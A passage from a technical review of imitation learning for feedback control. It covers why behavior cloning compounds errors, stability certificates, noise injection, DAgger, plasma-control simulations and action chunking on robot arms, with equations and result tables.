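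How many derivatives the learner needs to match depends on the expert's loop. Suppose inputs of size $v$ can cause a gap of order $v^{1/r}$. Mistakes must then be of order $d^r$ to sustain a gap of size $d$. If the learner has matched the first $k$ derivatives, the remaining mistakes are of order $d^{k+1}$, which is too small to sustain the gap when $k+1 > r$ and $d$ is small. Under exponential incremental stability, $r = 1$, so first derivatives are enough. For a loop with square-root behavior, like the example with $p = 1$ from Tu and colleagues, $r = 2$, so the learner also needs second derivatives.

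Pfrommer and colleagues also prove that plain behavior cloning, which matches no derivatives, is enough when $r < 1$. But few physical plants meet this condition, because it requires that a small change in the motor's force change the next state less than proportionally, and most motors respond proportionally.

If the expert is exponentially stable and is among the candidate policies, the first-order method keeps the gap below a constant times $q\ln n/(\delta n)$ with probability $1-\delta$. The learner needs no model of the plant, but it needs the expert's slopes, meaning how its actions change with the state, as well as the actions themselves. If the expert is a neural network or a formula, software can compute the slopes by differentiating it. Otherwise one can estimate them by asking the expert what it would do at slightly shifted states. The simulated humanoid in the tests has 376 state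 variables and 17 actions, which makes 6,392 slopes at every recorded state. Estimating them takes at least 376 extra questions per state, which a human demonstrator could hardly answer.

### Certificates from a model

For linear plants, there is an efficient way to impose stability. Havens and Hu (2021), in *On Imitation Learning of Linear Control Policies*, fit a gain $K$ to noisy demonstrations, given the matrices $A$ and $B$. The loop is stable exactly when some positive definite matrix $P$ makes the quantity $x^\top P x$ shrink at every step. Such a quantity is a *Lyapunov function*, a kind of energy that the controller drains from the system. The condition multiplies the unknowns $P$ and $K$ together, which makes it awkward to search over. Substituting $Q = P^{-1}$ and $Y = KP^{-1}$ turns it into a *linear matrix inequality*,

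$$\begin{bmatrix} Q & AQ + BY \\ (AQ+BY)^\top & Q \end{bmatrix} \succ 0,$$

where $\succ 0$ means positive definite. The pairs $(Q, Y)$ that satisfy it form a convex set, so standard software can find the nearest allowed pair after each training step. Afterwards, $K = YQ^{-1}$. For the plant $x_{t+1} = 1.5\,x_t + u_t$, the inequality says that $K$ lies between $-2.5$ and $-0.5$, the range found earlier, so the substitution loses nothing.

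The certificate covers every state if the plant is linear, but the constant in the execution bound can still be large. If the recordings contain only zeros and the learner favors small gains, as Havens and Hu's does, it will choose a gain just beyond $-0.5$. At $-0.51$, the loop factor is 0.99, and a bias of 0.001 produces a gap of 0.1, about 70 times the gap under the expert's gain.

A second inequality adds a safety margin by keeping the loop's amplification of disturbances below a chosen level $g$. The small-gain theorem then guarantees stability for every model error with amplification up to $1/g$. In the example, $g = 2$ restricts the gain to between $-2$ and $-1$. Any such gain stabilizes every plant whose coefficient lies between 1 and 2, and gives a loop factor below 0.5 on the assumed plant. The engineer has to choose $g$, and if the expert lacks the required margin, the imitator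 will match the expert less closely. On random plants with experts close to the edge of stability, Havens and Hu found that ordinary fitting often produced unstable loops, while the constrained fits were always stable.

*Imitation Learning with Stability and Safety Guarantees* (Yin, Seiler and colleagues, 2020) extends the idea to neural policies on a linear plant that the learner knows exactly. The proof replaces each neuron with a range of possible straight-line responses. For example, for inputs between $-1$ and $1$, the function $\tanh v$ lies between the lines $0.76\,v$ and $v$. If $x^\top Px$ shrinks for every combination of responses in these ranges, it shrinks for the actual network. This gives an ellipsoid of starting states, inside limits that the engineer sets, from which the state stays within the limits and converges to zero.

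Training balances how accurately the imitator copies the expert against the size of this ellipsoid. In a lane-keeping task, giving size five times as much weight increased the ellipsoid's volume by about a tenth, but the steering followed the expert's less closely. In an aircraft example, the imitators' ellipsoids were larger than the expert's own.

The certified networks have only 20 to 32 neurons, because the computation grows steeply with the number of neurons. In the pendulum example, the algorithm stopped while the network still differed somewhat from the matrices for which the inequality held, so the final network needs a separate check, which is easy once its weights are fixed. The pendulum's limits allow tilts of up to 2.5 radians, at which the linear model overstates the pull of gravity about fourfold. This error is probably on the safe side, but the certificate applies only to the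 linear model. It also guarantees convergence to a fixed point rather than incremental stability, so it does not by itself supply the constants $C$ and $\rho$ in the execution bound.

*Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021) trains a policy for nonlinear plants together with a neural Lyapunov function. An optimization program either proves that the function decreases or returns a counterexample for further training. The demonstrations include a pendulum and simple drones. The method shows that neural policies can be certified stable on some nonlinear plants, though it does not use imitation.

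### A correcting layer under the imitator

Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning*, train an imitator by matching slopes on a model that is only partly right, and add an adaptive controller underneath it. This controller runs a model-based prediction alongside the real plant and treats any difference between the two as the effect of an unknown force. It smooths its estimate of this force and adds an action to cancel the force.

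By the triangle inequality, the distance between the real run and the expert's run is at most the sum of two terms:

$$\rho_{\text{imitation}} + \rho_{\text{model}}.$$

The first term is the distance between imitator and expert on the model, and it shrinks roughly like $1/n$. The second is the distance between the real plant and the model when the imitator controls both, and extra demonstrations do not reduce it. Computing it requires knowing how fast the unknown forces and the noise can grow with the state. In the paper's simulation with four state variables, adding such forces and noise made the imitator lose control, and the extra layer kept the gap bounded.

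The layer makes the real plant behave like the model under the imitator, so it cannot repair an imitator that is unstable on the model. Its guarantee requires the imitator's loop on the model to be contracting, meaning that nearby runs approach each other exponentially. Gahlawat and colleagues assume contraction only for the expert's loop and argue informally that the layer can treat the difference between the expert's and imitator's policies as another disturbance. In a follow-up, *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning*, Aboudonia and Hovakimyan (2026) write that this point would benefit from a more thorough analysis, and they choose the size of the guaranteed region empirically.

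Their bound on the effect of random noise has a related weakness. It is proved only to be finite for each horizon, and it allows the gap to grow at every step by a factor of $L_{\text{loop}}$, the largest slope of the imitator's loop. If $L_{\text{loop}} = 1.1$, the gap can grow 1.6-million-fold over their 150-step demonstrations. Their simulated drone avoids the worst of this problem because a conventional controller, designed from a known linear model, already stabilizes it, and the imitator only moves the target position.

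### How good the model has to be

| Method | Required knowledge of the plant | Where the guarantee holds |
|---|---|---|
| Tu and colleagues | The plant itself, and how stable the expert's loop is | Runs from a bounded set of starting states |
| Pfrommer and colleagues | Only that the expert's loop is stable, but also the expert's slopes | A thin tube around the expert's path |
| Havens and Hu | $A$ and $B$, exactly or within a stated error | Every state, if the plant is linear |
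| Yin and colleagues | $A$ and $B$ exactly | An ellipsoid inside chosen limits |
| Gahlawat and colleagues | A model, and limits on its error | Within a fixed distance of the training runs |

All of these methods except slope matching assume knowledge that the learner lacks in the impossibility proofs, so their theorems do not cover the hard case.

The usual reply is that engineers often have an approximate model, and a controller can stabilize the plant even when that model has large errors. A gain of $-1.5$ stabilizes every plant $x_{t+1} = \alpha x_t + u_t$ with $\alpha$ between 0.5 and 2.5. The two stable plants that defeat every smooth imitator differ by 2.375 in one entry of their matrices, and a model accurate to within 1 in that entry would be enough to choose a response that works. The unstable construction in many dimensions needs a more accurate model. Its stretching factor is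 4, so the model would have to predict the direction of the plant's movement to within about 14 degrees at every step.

This reply depends on where the model comes from. Gahlawat and colleagues stress that a model learned from demonstrations is guaranteed to be accurate only on those demonstrations. It can be wrong in the directions that the expert never visited. For example, fitting a model to the demonstrations could not have distinguished the earlier plants $1.5\,x + u$ and $0.9\,x + 0.5\,u$. The model therefore has to come from physics or separate experiments, which is realistic for a drone or a car but much less so for a robot hand folding cloth.

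Imitating an expert can be useful even when the model is good enough to certify a controller. Havens and Hu point to goals that are hard to write as an objective function, such as comfortable driving. Yin and colleagues use imitation for speed: their network computed 500 steps of steering in about 0.01 seconds on a laptop, while the expert, which solves an optimization problem based on the model, took 0.38 seconds. Assuming a known plant adds no restriction with such an expert, because the expert already needs the model. When a person demonstrates a task on a poorly understood plant, the learner has neither a model nor the expert's slopes, and none of these methods can guarantee that its loop is stable.

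## Simulations in which the dynamics are known

In a simulation, the experimenter knows the rule $f$ even if the learner does not. The experimenter can therefore check whether the plant is stable without control, start the expert and imitator from exactly the same state, and change one part of the setup at a time.

### A stable plant that cloning destabilizes

Simchowitz and colleagues turned their construction for stable plants into a benchmark. They simulated only one plant of the pair, the one whose expert cancels a useful coupling, and chose a mild value of the free parameter, 1/8. The state has four variables. Near zero, the two that matter follow

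$$x_{t+1} = \begin{bmatrix} 1.125 & 0.1875 \\ -0.1875 & 0.75 \end{bmatrix} x_t + u_t.$$

Both eigenvalues of the plant are 0.9375, so it is stable without control, and the expert's loop is stable too. The unknown function $g$ was a small random neural network. The imitators were also small networks, so that they could represent the expert, and each trained on 8,192 demonstrations. The expert keeps the first coordinate at zero, so error was measured as the largest value this coordinate reached under the imitator in runs of up to 32 steps. Five training runs, each tested from 16 starting states, gave 80 test runs.

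During a single training run of plain behavior cloning, the error on held-out demonstrations fell while the execution error rose. A linear imitator shows how this can happen. Suppose it ignores the first coordinate and has so far learned a fraction $s$ of the expert's response to the second. Its loop then has the eigenvalues

$$0.9375 \pm 0.1875\,\sqrt{s}.$$

The on-expert error shrinks in proportion to $1-s$, but the loop becomes unstable once $s$ exceeds one ninth. At $s = 1$ the fit is perfect, and a deviation in the first coordinate grows by a factor of 1.125 per step, or about 43-fold over 32 steps. As the imitator copies the expert more closely, it removes more of the coupling that kept the plant stable, so choosing the version of the network with the lowest validation loss would be a mistake.

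Taking random actions, drawn from a Gaussian with variance 1/6 in each coordinate, and taking no action both did better than every learned policy. Their errors were larger at first, but the plant damped them. The measure is somewhat biased toward these two policies, because it includes only the first coordinate and doesn't count how badly they copy the expert's actions. The results still show that the plant did not cause the error growth.

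Diffusion policies, which generate an action by removing noise from a random starting value in several steps, did better than plain cloning. *Replica noising*, a form of data augmentation that adds noise, also did better. Policies that committed to several actions at a time avoided exponential error growth. Simchowitz and colleagues attribute this to the plant's stability while each sequence runs.

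The impossibility theorem concerns a pair of plants, and this experiment used only one, so the theorem does not imply that the plain imitator must fail here. An imitator that happened to respond to the first coordinate as the expert does would have stayed on course. The benchmark shows that, among the many policies that fit the data, ordinary training on this plant tends to find one that fails. The theorem does not establish this.

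Zhang and colleagues found the same in a version with six state variables and only 100 demonstrations of 64 steps. All their imitators reached a training error of at most $10^{-6}$, yet the errors of the one that chose a single action at a time still compounded exponentially. An error that grows by a factor of 1.125 per step is about 1,900 times larger after 64 steps.

Simchowitz and colleagues connect their results to *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* (2023), by Adam Block, Dylan Foster and others. They say it attributes the difficulty of behavior cloning more to the feedback between the plant and an imperfect imitator than to instability in the plant itself. It also found that the choice of optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the network's weights, can make a real difference when the policy runs. This is plausible, since many policies fit the recordings equally well and the optimizer helps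 determine which one training produces. On the benchmark, feedback must be the cause because the plant alone is stable. For a pole on a cart, feedback is only part of the explanation, since a policy with no feedback fails too.

### Experts with adjustable stability

The benchmark holds stability fixed. In 2021, Tu and colleagues had already tried varying it, using a plant with ten state variables that each follow

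$$x_{t+1} = 0.7\,x_t + 0.3\;\frac{x_t + h(x_t) + u_t}{1+|x_t|^p}.$$

Here $h$ is a random neural network that acts on the whole state. The expert plays $-h(x_t)$, which leaves the loop described earlier. In that loop, gaps near zero close more slowly when $p$ is larger. Each learner received 250 runs of 100 steps. The table gives the median distance between the final states of the expert and the imitator. The stability penalty is a soft version of the constraint in Tu and colleagues' theory.

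| $p$ | Behavior cloning | Cloning with a stability penalty | DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 2.07 | 1.90 | 0.95 |

Every method did worse as the expert's loop became less stable. From $p = 1$ to $p = 5$, the imitator's action error along its own runs rose nearly sevenfold for behavior cloning but only by about a fifth for DAgger. The trend agrees with the theory, but $p$ changes more than the expert's stability. The plant divides every action by $1+|x|^p$, so a larger $p$ also weakens the effect of actions where $|x| > 1$ and strengthens it where $|x| < 1$. The horizon was always 100, so the experiment does not show how the error grows with task length.

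Tu and colleagues also tested a linear plant that was strongly unstable without control. Its largest eigenvalue had magnitude 3.6, enough to multiply a deviation by about $10^{14}$ over the 25 steps of the task. The expert was the *linear-quadratic regulator*, the controller that minimizes a weighted sum of squared states and actions. Even with 200 demonstrations, behavior cloning ended a median distance of 504 from the goal. For their own DAgger-like method, imposing the stability constraint helped noticeably only when data were scarce and the expert was close to instability. They take this as a sign that good policies tend to be stabilizing even when stability is not imposed. Behavior cloning's failure suggests that this depends heavily on where the data come from.

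The last test used a simulated Laikago, a four-legged robot, walking sideways while random forces pushed it. The expert planned the contact forces of the feet by repeatedly solving an optimization problem. Additional demonstrations reduced the clone's action error at a target speed of 0.2 meters per second, but not at 0.3 or 0.4. All imitators fell sooner at higher speeds, although a version of the DAgger-like method that kept its earlier data did not fall at 0.2 or 0.3.

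Tu and colleagues take higher speed to mean that the expert's loop is less stable, but they did not measure its stability. The imitators also lacked the body's linear velocity, which the expert used and which a real robot of this kind cannot measure directly. Knowing it presumably matters more at higher speeds. The quadruped is therefore weaker evidence than the ten-variable plant, where the formula determines how stable the expert's loop is.

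### Disturbing the expert on purpose

A learner sees few corrections if the expert never strays. *Noise injection* produces more of them by adding random disturbances to the expert's actions as the plant carries them out, while recording the undisturbed actions as labels. In the earlier example, the plant is $x_{t+1} = 1.5\,x_t + u_t$, the expert is $u_t = -1.2\,x_t$, and demonstrations start at zero. One disturbance moves the state away from zero, and the expert's next action then reveals the gain exactly.

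If the recorder stores the disturbed action as the label, instead of the action the expert chose, each label contains an error about as large as the state that the disturbances produce. After $N$ steps, a least-squares estimate of the gain has a standard error of about $0.95/\sqrt N$. Larger disturbances don't reduce the standard error, because they enlarge the label errors and the states in the same proportion.

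Zhang and colleagues tested the method with two standard simulated robots: HalfCheetah, a flat two-legged runner with six motors, and Humanoid, which has 17. The experts were existing policies trained by reinforcement learning, and each run lasted 300 steps. Each step's disturbance had a random direction and a fixed total size $\sigma$. For HalfCheetah, they tried sizes from 0.01 to 1. Motor commands range from $-1$ to $1$, and a size of 1 typically disturbs each motor by about 0.4. For Humanoid, they stopped at 0.25, or about 0.06 per motor, because larger disturbances made the expert itself fall too often.

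When noise disturbed half of the runs, HalfCheetah imitators earned clearly more reward than plain clones once the noise was large enough. In a separate test with every run disturbed, clean labels improved performance, while noisy labels were catastrophic at noise sizes of 0.5 and 1.

Zhang and colleagues varied the share of undisturbed runs from none to all at $\sigma = 0.5$. The exact share made little difference once the data contained enough disturbed runs. In theory, the data should also include some undisturbed runs. In many dimensions, random disturbances of a fixed size almost never leave the state close to the expert's own path, so without undisturbed runs the learner may never see what the expert does there.

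They also compared noise injection with two methods that collect data in rounds, DAgger and DART. DART, which Michael Laskey and colleagues introduced in 2017, disturbs the expert with noise shaped to resemble the imitator's errors. Both methods received the same number of runs as noise injection, divided into five rounds. On HalfCheetah, plain noise injection matched them without running the imitator during data collection. On Humanoid, DAgger and DART sometimes did worse than noise injection, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to poor early imitators in DAgger and overly strong noise in DART. The published Humanoid curves omit error bars, so the size of noise injection's advantage is uncertain.

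The experiment kept the plant, the expert and the training procedure the same, so it isolates the effect of the data. Demonstrations that contained recoveries produced better policies. The experiment does not measure the stability of the robots directly. The best evidence that HalfCheetah is unstable without feedback is that imitators failed badly when they committed to several actions at a time. Reward is also a loose measure of imitation, since a runner can fall out of step with the expert and still run just as fast.

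### A plasma whose expert is stable in one sense

In the plasma that Xia and colleagues study, the expert's field leaves every particle drifting at constant speed. If $f_t(x,v)$ is the density of particles at position $x$ with velocity $v$, then

$$f_t(x,v) = f_0(x - vt,\, v).$$

Fast particles overtake slow ones, which shears a ripple into ever finer stripes. At any one position, the stripes of different velocities nearly cancel, so the electric field fades exponentially. Physicists call this *phase mixing*.

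The stripes never fade, however, because free drift only moves the values of $f$ around, so the root-mean-square distance between two different densities stays the same. Xia and colleagues present the plasma as a case in which cloning fails although the controlled system is exponentially stable. That is true of the field, but the full state is not exponentially incrementally stable, because two runs of the expert that start from different densities never converge.

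The stripes also complicate Xia and colleagues' impossibility proof. The constructed imitator's tiny field, of size $\varepsilon$, excites a ripple that grows exponentially in the linear approximation. They have to show that the remaining terms stay small until the field reaches a fixed size. Those terms involve the slope of the density in velocity, which gets steeper as the stripes get finer. They bound this effect by a polynomial in time. Since the imitator fails after a time proportional to $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, it is enough to keep the initial ripple below a constant divided by $\ln^4(1/\varepsilon)$.

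### How strong the guarantee for online imitation is

Xia and colleagues' polynomial guarantee for training on the imitator's own runs, which they call online imitation, looks weaker once the exponents are written out. Let $\varepsilon$ now be the total root-mean-square error along those runs, scaled up slightly to allow for a chosen probability of failure. The plasma's field $E_t$ then satisfies

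$$\|E_t\| \le C_1 e^{-C_2 t} + C_1\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,(1+t)^9 \qquad \text{for } t \le c\,\varepsilon^{-2/9}.$$

The first term is the expert's decay. The second grows polynomially, but with a high power. It exceeds $C_1$ once $1+t$ passes $\varepsilon^{-1/18}$, so doubling that time requires an error about 262,000 times smaller.

With all constants set to one and $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, the bound is informative only until about $t = 1$. An exponential instability that starts at $10^{-6}$ and grows at the earlier rate of 0.257 does not reach 1 until about $t = 54$. The polynomial guarantee lasts longer than the exponential growth takes to reach 1 only for errors below roughly $10^{-47}$. The theorem shows that the two kinds of training error differ in principle, but for any accuracy a neural network could reach, the case for online imitation has to rest on the simulations.

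### What the plasma simulations found

The simulated streams moved at average velocities of 2.4 and $-2.4$, and each test lasted 80 units of time. The imitators received the last 50 readings from four density sensors and set the first eight wave components of the external field. DAgger started from a clone trained on 400 expert runs. It then collected 800 more runs, in which the clone acted with probability 0.6 and the expert otherwise, and trained on the expert's labels. Xia and colleagues cut off runs that were already out of control.

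For a comparison with equal data, they trained one clone on 1,200 expert runs and another on 400 clean and 800 disturbed ones. Another controller, which used no learning, reconstructed the field from the current four readings and cancelled it. The table covers 60 new starting states. The last column gives the average time at which the electric energy passed 1, ignoring the first 20 time units and counting runs that never passed 1 as 80.

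| Controller | Median energy at $t = 60$ | Average time until the energy passes 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.0000004 | 80 |
| Reconstruction from current readings | 2.5 | 40.2 |
| Clone, 1,200 expert runs | 0.75 | 61.3 |
| Clone, 400 clean and 800 disturbed runs | 0.62 | 61.4 |
| DAgger, one round | 0.034 | 74.8 |

One round of DAgger lowered the energy about 22-fold compared with the clone that had the same number of runs. It delayed the instability but did not remove it. The energy was still about 86,000 times the expert's, and some runs passed the threshold before the end. A second round did not improve the result further. In a different unstable plasma, with a small beam of fast particles in a slower background, DAgger reduced the median energy from 9.8 to 0.38.

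The reconstruction did poorly because four evenly spaced sensors can't tell apart, at any single moment, the two ripples that Xia and colleagues start the plasma with. Between neighboring sensors, the ripple they number 5 completes exactly one more cycle than the one they number 1. Telling the two apart requires knowing how the readings change over time, and the learned policies had that history.

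The demonstrations also seem to leave out one of the two unstable ripples. By the paper's criterion, an uncontrolled ripple grows only if its wavenumber $k$ satisfies $k^2 < M$, where $M$ depends on the two streams and is about 0.27 here. On the simulated ring, the ripples with one and two waves are therefore unstable, and all shorter ones are stable. Xia and colleagues call both of their starting ripples unstable, but if their numbers count waves around the ring, the one with five waves is stable. The ripple with two waves is missing from the start, and the expert's free drift cannot create it. In that case, the simulation would resemble the theorem more closely than its description suggests.

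This may also explain why noise helped in HalfCheetah and did so little here. Xia and colleagues scaled the noise in each wave component to 0.002 times the normal variation of the expert's action in that component. This noise is tiny, and it almost vanishes in components the expert doesn't use, which are the ones where the learner needed examples. They conclude that broadening the data generically cannot replace runs of the learner itself. The experiment supports that conclusion only for noise of this size and shape. A fairer test would use equal noise in all eight components, as large as the expert could tolerate.

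### From mechanism to frequency

Experiments like these are well suited to identifying causes, and a single well-chosen plant is enough to do so. If the plant is stable without control, error growth under a trained imitator must come from the imitator's feedback. If performance collapses when only the labels change from clean to noisy, the label noise caused the collapse.

These simulations don't measure how often cloned policies fail this way in practice, because nobody sampled the systems from the tasks that people actually use. Simchowitz and colleagues built theirs to be hard, and Xia and colleagues chose plasmas known to be unstable. HalfCheetah and Humanoid are popular because they are convenient for comparing algorithms.

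The experts also differed from most demonstrators in that they were all computer programs and acted without noise, apart from deliberate disturbances. A person guiding a robot arm wobbles and corrects, which may provide some of the examples of recovery that the benchmark leaves out. But people also act inconsistently in similar situations, which makes the labels worse. The simulations don't show which effect is larger, so real demonstrations could make compounding either milder or more severe. Estimating how often compounding occurs would require a broad sample of real tasks and, for each one, a test of whether the trained imitator amplifies small disturbances.

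## Action chunking on robots and the stability it assumes

Robot manipulation is a natural place to look for such a sample, and almost every recent policy in that field uses *action chunking*. The policy predicts the next several actions from one observation, and the robot executes some or all of them before the policy receives another. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) trace the current form of the method to two systems from 2023, ACT and Diffusion Policy. In their tests, chunking often raised success rates by 20 percentage points or more. This is surprising because the robot runs open loop during a chunk, and control engineers usually try to keep open-loop periods short. One explanation is that the plant is stable during the chunk, which depends on what the policy's actions command.

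### What a position command does to the plant

An arm's motors produce torques, but a learned policy usually outputs a target position $a$. A *proportional-derivative (PD) controller* turns the target into a torque:

$$\tau = K_p\,(a - q) - K_d\,\dot q + g(q).$$

$q$ is the joint's angle and $\dot q$ is its velocity. The stiffness $K_p$ acts like a spring that pulls the joint toward the target, the damping $K_d$ acts like friction, and $g(q)$ cancels gravity. In Robomimic and Libero, two widely used collections of simulated manipulation tasks, this controller runs 500 times a second and the policy runs 20 times a second, so the controller makes 25 corrections for every action.

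Suppose two copies of a joint receive the same torques, but one starts slightly faster. It stays faster, so the gap between their positions keeps widening. If they receive the same target positions instead, the gap $e$ obeys $m\ddot e + K_d\dot e + K_p e = 0$, where $m$ is the joint's inertia. This is the equation of a spring with friction, so the gap shrinks exponentially. A plant that is not stable under torque commands can therefore be open-loop stable under position commands. Zhang and colleagues rely on this when they apply their theory of chunking to robot arms.

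However, many policies command a displacement from the current position rather than an absolute target. Suppose the arm covers 30 percent of the distance to its target in one step:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + 0.3\,(a_t - x_t).$$

When two arms follow the same absolute targets, the gap between them shrinks by 30 percent at every step. But if the policy commands a displacement $\Delta_t$ from the measured position, the target is $a_t = x_t + \Delta_t$, and the arm follows $x_{t+1} = x_t + 0.3\,\Delta_t$. Two arms given the same displacements therefore stay the same distance apart. The standard actions in Robomimic and Libero are displacements from the measured position.

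Loose objects cause a second problem. If two identical arms receive the same commands but the cup in front of each starts in a different place, the cups' positions do not converge. No plant that includes loose objects can therefore satisfy the global definition of exponential incremental stability, though the arm alone might.

### Controller gains and the size of the error

The gains $K_p$ and $K_d$ also affect how much an imitator's mistakes move the arm. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (Seo, 2026) analyzes this effect, building on *Tune to Learn* (2026), which found that cloned policies did best with soft, heavily damped controllers, even though validation loss was higher with those controllers.

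If the imitator's target is wrong by $\xi$, the joint's deviation from the expert's path follows

$$m\ddot e = -K_p\,e - K_d\,\dot e + K_p\,\xi.$$

The stiffness appears twice. It pulls the joint back, but it also multiplies the mistake. If the mistakes are independent from moment to moment, with strength $\sigma^2$, the variance of the deviation settles at

$$\frac{\sigma^2 K_p}{2K_d}.$$

Doubling the stiffness doubles the variance, and doubling the damping halves it. Seo checked this by simulating a joint of unit mass for one second at 50 actions per second, with random mistakes of the same size at every setting. A run counted as a failure if the deviation reached 0.3.

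| $K_p$ | $K_d$ | Slowest decay factor per step | Variance of the deviation | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 0.974 | 0.012 | 1% |
| 100 | 40 | 0.948 | 0.025 | 26% |
| 50 | 20 | 0.943 | 0.025 | 22% |
| 100 | 20 | 0.819 | 0.050 | 75% |

The controller whose gaps close most slowly did best, because it responds so weakly to one wrong target that its slow recovery hardly matters. The decay rate $\rho$ alone is therefore a poor predictor of how much damage mistakes do.

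This advantage depends on the mistakes being independent. Soft gains filter out jitter, but if the target is always wrong by 0.1, the joint comes to rest 0.1 away from where it should be, whatever the gains. The mistakes in this model also don't depend on how far the arm has strayed, so straying can't lead to larger mistakes, as it can for an imitator.

Seo also tested trained policies on a simulated arm that moves a can, with three training runs per setting. The expert's motion stayed the same, and only the controller and the matching target positions changed. The stiff, lightly damped controller had the lowest validation loss, 0.270, but 89 percent of its test runs exceeded the allowed joint error. The soft, heavily damped controller had a loss of 0.679, and none of its test runs exceeded the limit. Part of the difference in loss is probably due to scale, because a softer controller needs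 a more distant target to produce the same motion. The test also measured deviation from the expert rather than whether the can arrived. Still, the results show that validation loss can rank controllers in the wrong order.

### Why a long enough chunk can stabilize the loop

Zhang and colleagues describe a chunk as the list of actions a policy $\hat\pi$ chooses when it controls a model $\hat f$ for $\ell$ steps, starting from the observed state. This simulation is only a way of describing the chunk, because a real network outputs the list directly.

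They assume that the plant $f$ is exponentially incrementally stable in open loop, with constants $C$ and $\rho$, and that the simulated closed loop of the policy $\hat\pi$ and the model $\hat f$ is stable with the same constants. They also assume that the policy's action changes by at most $L$ per unit of change in the state. They do not require the model to resemble the plant or the policy to resemble the expert.

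Now take two runs that are a distance $D$ apart at the start of a chunk. If both executed the same actions, the plant would reduce this gap to at most $C\rho^\ell D$ by the end. Their actions differ, but less and less, because the simulated runs converge. The actions $s$ steps into the chunk differ by at most $LC\rho^s D$, and by the end of the chunk the plant has reduced the effect of that difference by a further $C\rho^{\ell-1-s}$. The product is $LC^2\rho^{\ell-1}D$ for every $s$, and there are $\ell$ such terms. The gap at the end of the chunk is therefore at most

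$$\big(C\rho^{\ell} + \ell\,L\,C^2\rho^{\ell-1}\big)\,D.$$

The factor $\ell$ grows slowly while $\rho^{\ell-1}$ shrinks exponentially, so a long enough chunk leaves the runs closer together than they started. Proposition 3.1 makes this precise. If

$$\ell > \frac{\log\big(\mathrm{poly}(L, C)\big)}{\log(1/\rho)},$$

where poly stands for some polynomial, then the chunked policy and the real plant form an exponentially incrementally stable loop. Its gaps shrink by $\sqrt\rho$ per step instead of $\rho$, and its constant is larger than $C$. (The proposition also takes $\rho$ to be at least $1/e$, which loses no generality.)

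Once the imitator's loop is stable, its execution error is at most proportional to its on-expert error, by an argument like the one given earlier for stable imitator loops. Theorem 1 states this for chunks:

$$E_{\text{traj}}(\hat\pi) \le \text{constant} \times E_{\text{expert}}(\hat\pi),$$

where the on-expert error is now the squared difference between each predicted chunk and the actions the expert took. The constant depends on $L$, $C$ and $\rho$ but not on the horizon. The theorem does not contradict the lower bound for stable plants, because a chunked policy's action depends on an earlier state and on its place in the chunk.

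With $C = 2$, $\rho = 0.9$ and $L = 5$, the factor in front of $D$ first falls below one at $\ell = 70$. Doubling $L$ raises this only to 78, because the threshold grows logarithmically with $L$. But at 20 actions per second, 70 steps take 3.5 seconds, and Lazzati and colleagues' robots executed only ten actions at a time. Zhang and colleagues describe the required lengths as small. They may be small in practice, because the bound is a worst case, but the theorem does not prove this.

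The assumption about the simulated loop also requires that the chunks the learned network predicts from nearby states become more alike toward their ends. Zhang and colleagues list this requirement as a limitation and suggest that one could enforce it during training, or that ordinary training might produce a network that meets it.

### The same argument on an unstable plant

The two stable plants with swapped experts show how strong the proposition is. The real plant is $x_{t+1} = 0.9\,x_t + u_t$, but the policy $u_t = 0.9\,x_t$ suits a plant with the opposite sign, $x_{t+1} = -0.9\,x_t + u_t$. If the policy chooses one action at a time, the state grows by a factor of 1.8 per step. A chunk computed by simulating the wrong plant starts with the same action, $0.9x$, which brings the simulated state to zero, so the remaining actions are all zero. The real state jumps to $1.8x$ and then shrinks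 by a tenth at each remaining step.

On an unstable plant, even a much better imitator can fail. Take $x_{t+1} = 1.5\,x_t + u_t$ and a policy with the expert's exact gain of $-1.2$, but let the chunk come from a model that has 1.4 in place of 1.5. With one action at a time the model plays no role, and the state shrinks to 0.3 of its size. Over a chunk of $\ell$ steps, the state is multiplied by

$$0.077\cdot 1.5^{\ell} + 0.923\cdot 0.2^{\ell}.$$

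The first term is the part of the motion that the slightly wrong actions do not cancel, and the plant multiplies it by 1.5 at every step. The table shows the factor by which a deviation changes over one chunk.

| Steps per chunk | Stable plant, wrong expert | Unstable plant, slightly wrong model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 1.46 | 0.27 |
| 7 | 0.96 | 1.31 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 4.4 |
| 20 | 0.24 | 256 |

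Chunks of seven steps or more stabilize the first loop and destabilize the second.

### Tool Hang and HalfCheetah

Zhang and colleagues tested the prediction on Tool Hang, a Robomimic task in which an arm must precisely insert and hang parts. They trained a deterministic expert that received the full state, recorded 100 of its runs, and trained imitators to predict chunks of various lengths. They then varied how many actions of each chunk the imitators executed, from one to the whole chunk. Executing slightly longer chunks greatly improved success. The length of the predicted chunk mattered much less, so the benefit does not come only from a richer training target. It also cannot come from hidden information or a human's pauses, because this expert had neither.

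Chunking failed badly on HalfCheetah. This robot has no position controller between the policy and its motors, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to open-loop instability. Both results agree with the theory, but the two tasks differ in much more than stability, because one involves a fixed arm that handles objects and the other a body that has to keep running.

### Old observations instead of chunks

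A chunk commits the robot to several actions and makes most of them depend on an old observation. Lazzati and colleagues separated these two effects with a *delayed policy*. At every step, this policy receives a new observation and predicts a new chunk, but the robot executes only the action that the chunk from, say, five steps ago assigned to the current step. The robot never commits to a sequence, but each action still depends on an observation that is a quarter of a second old.

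They trained one network on Libero-90, which has 90 tasks with 50 human demonstrations each, and a separate network on each of four Robomimic tasks, with 200 demonstrations per task. All networks predicted 20 actions, and only the way the robot executed them varied. In the table, "random delay" means that at every step the robot picks one of the ten latest chunks at random and executes that chunk's action for the step. "Averaging" means that it executes the mean of the ten chunks' actions for the step. The numbers are success rates in percent, for the best chunk length and fixed delay reported.

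| Task | One action | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 | 92.7 |
| Can | 83.7 | 97.2 | 93.5 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 | 80.6 |
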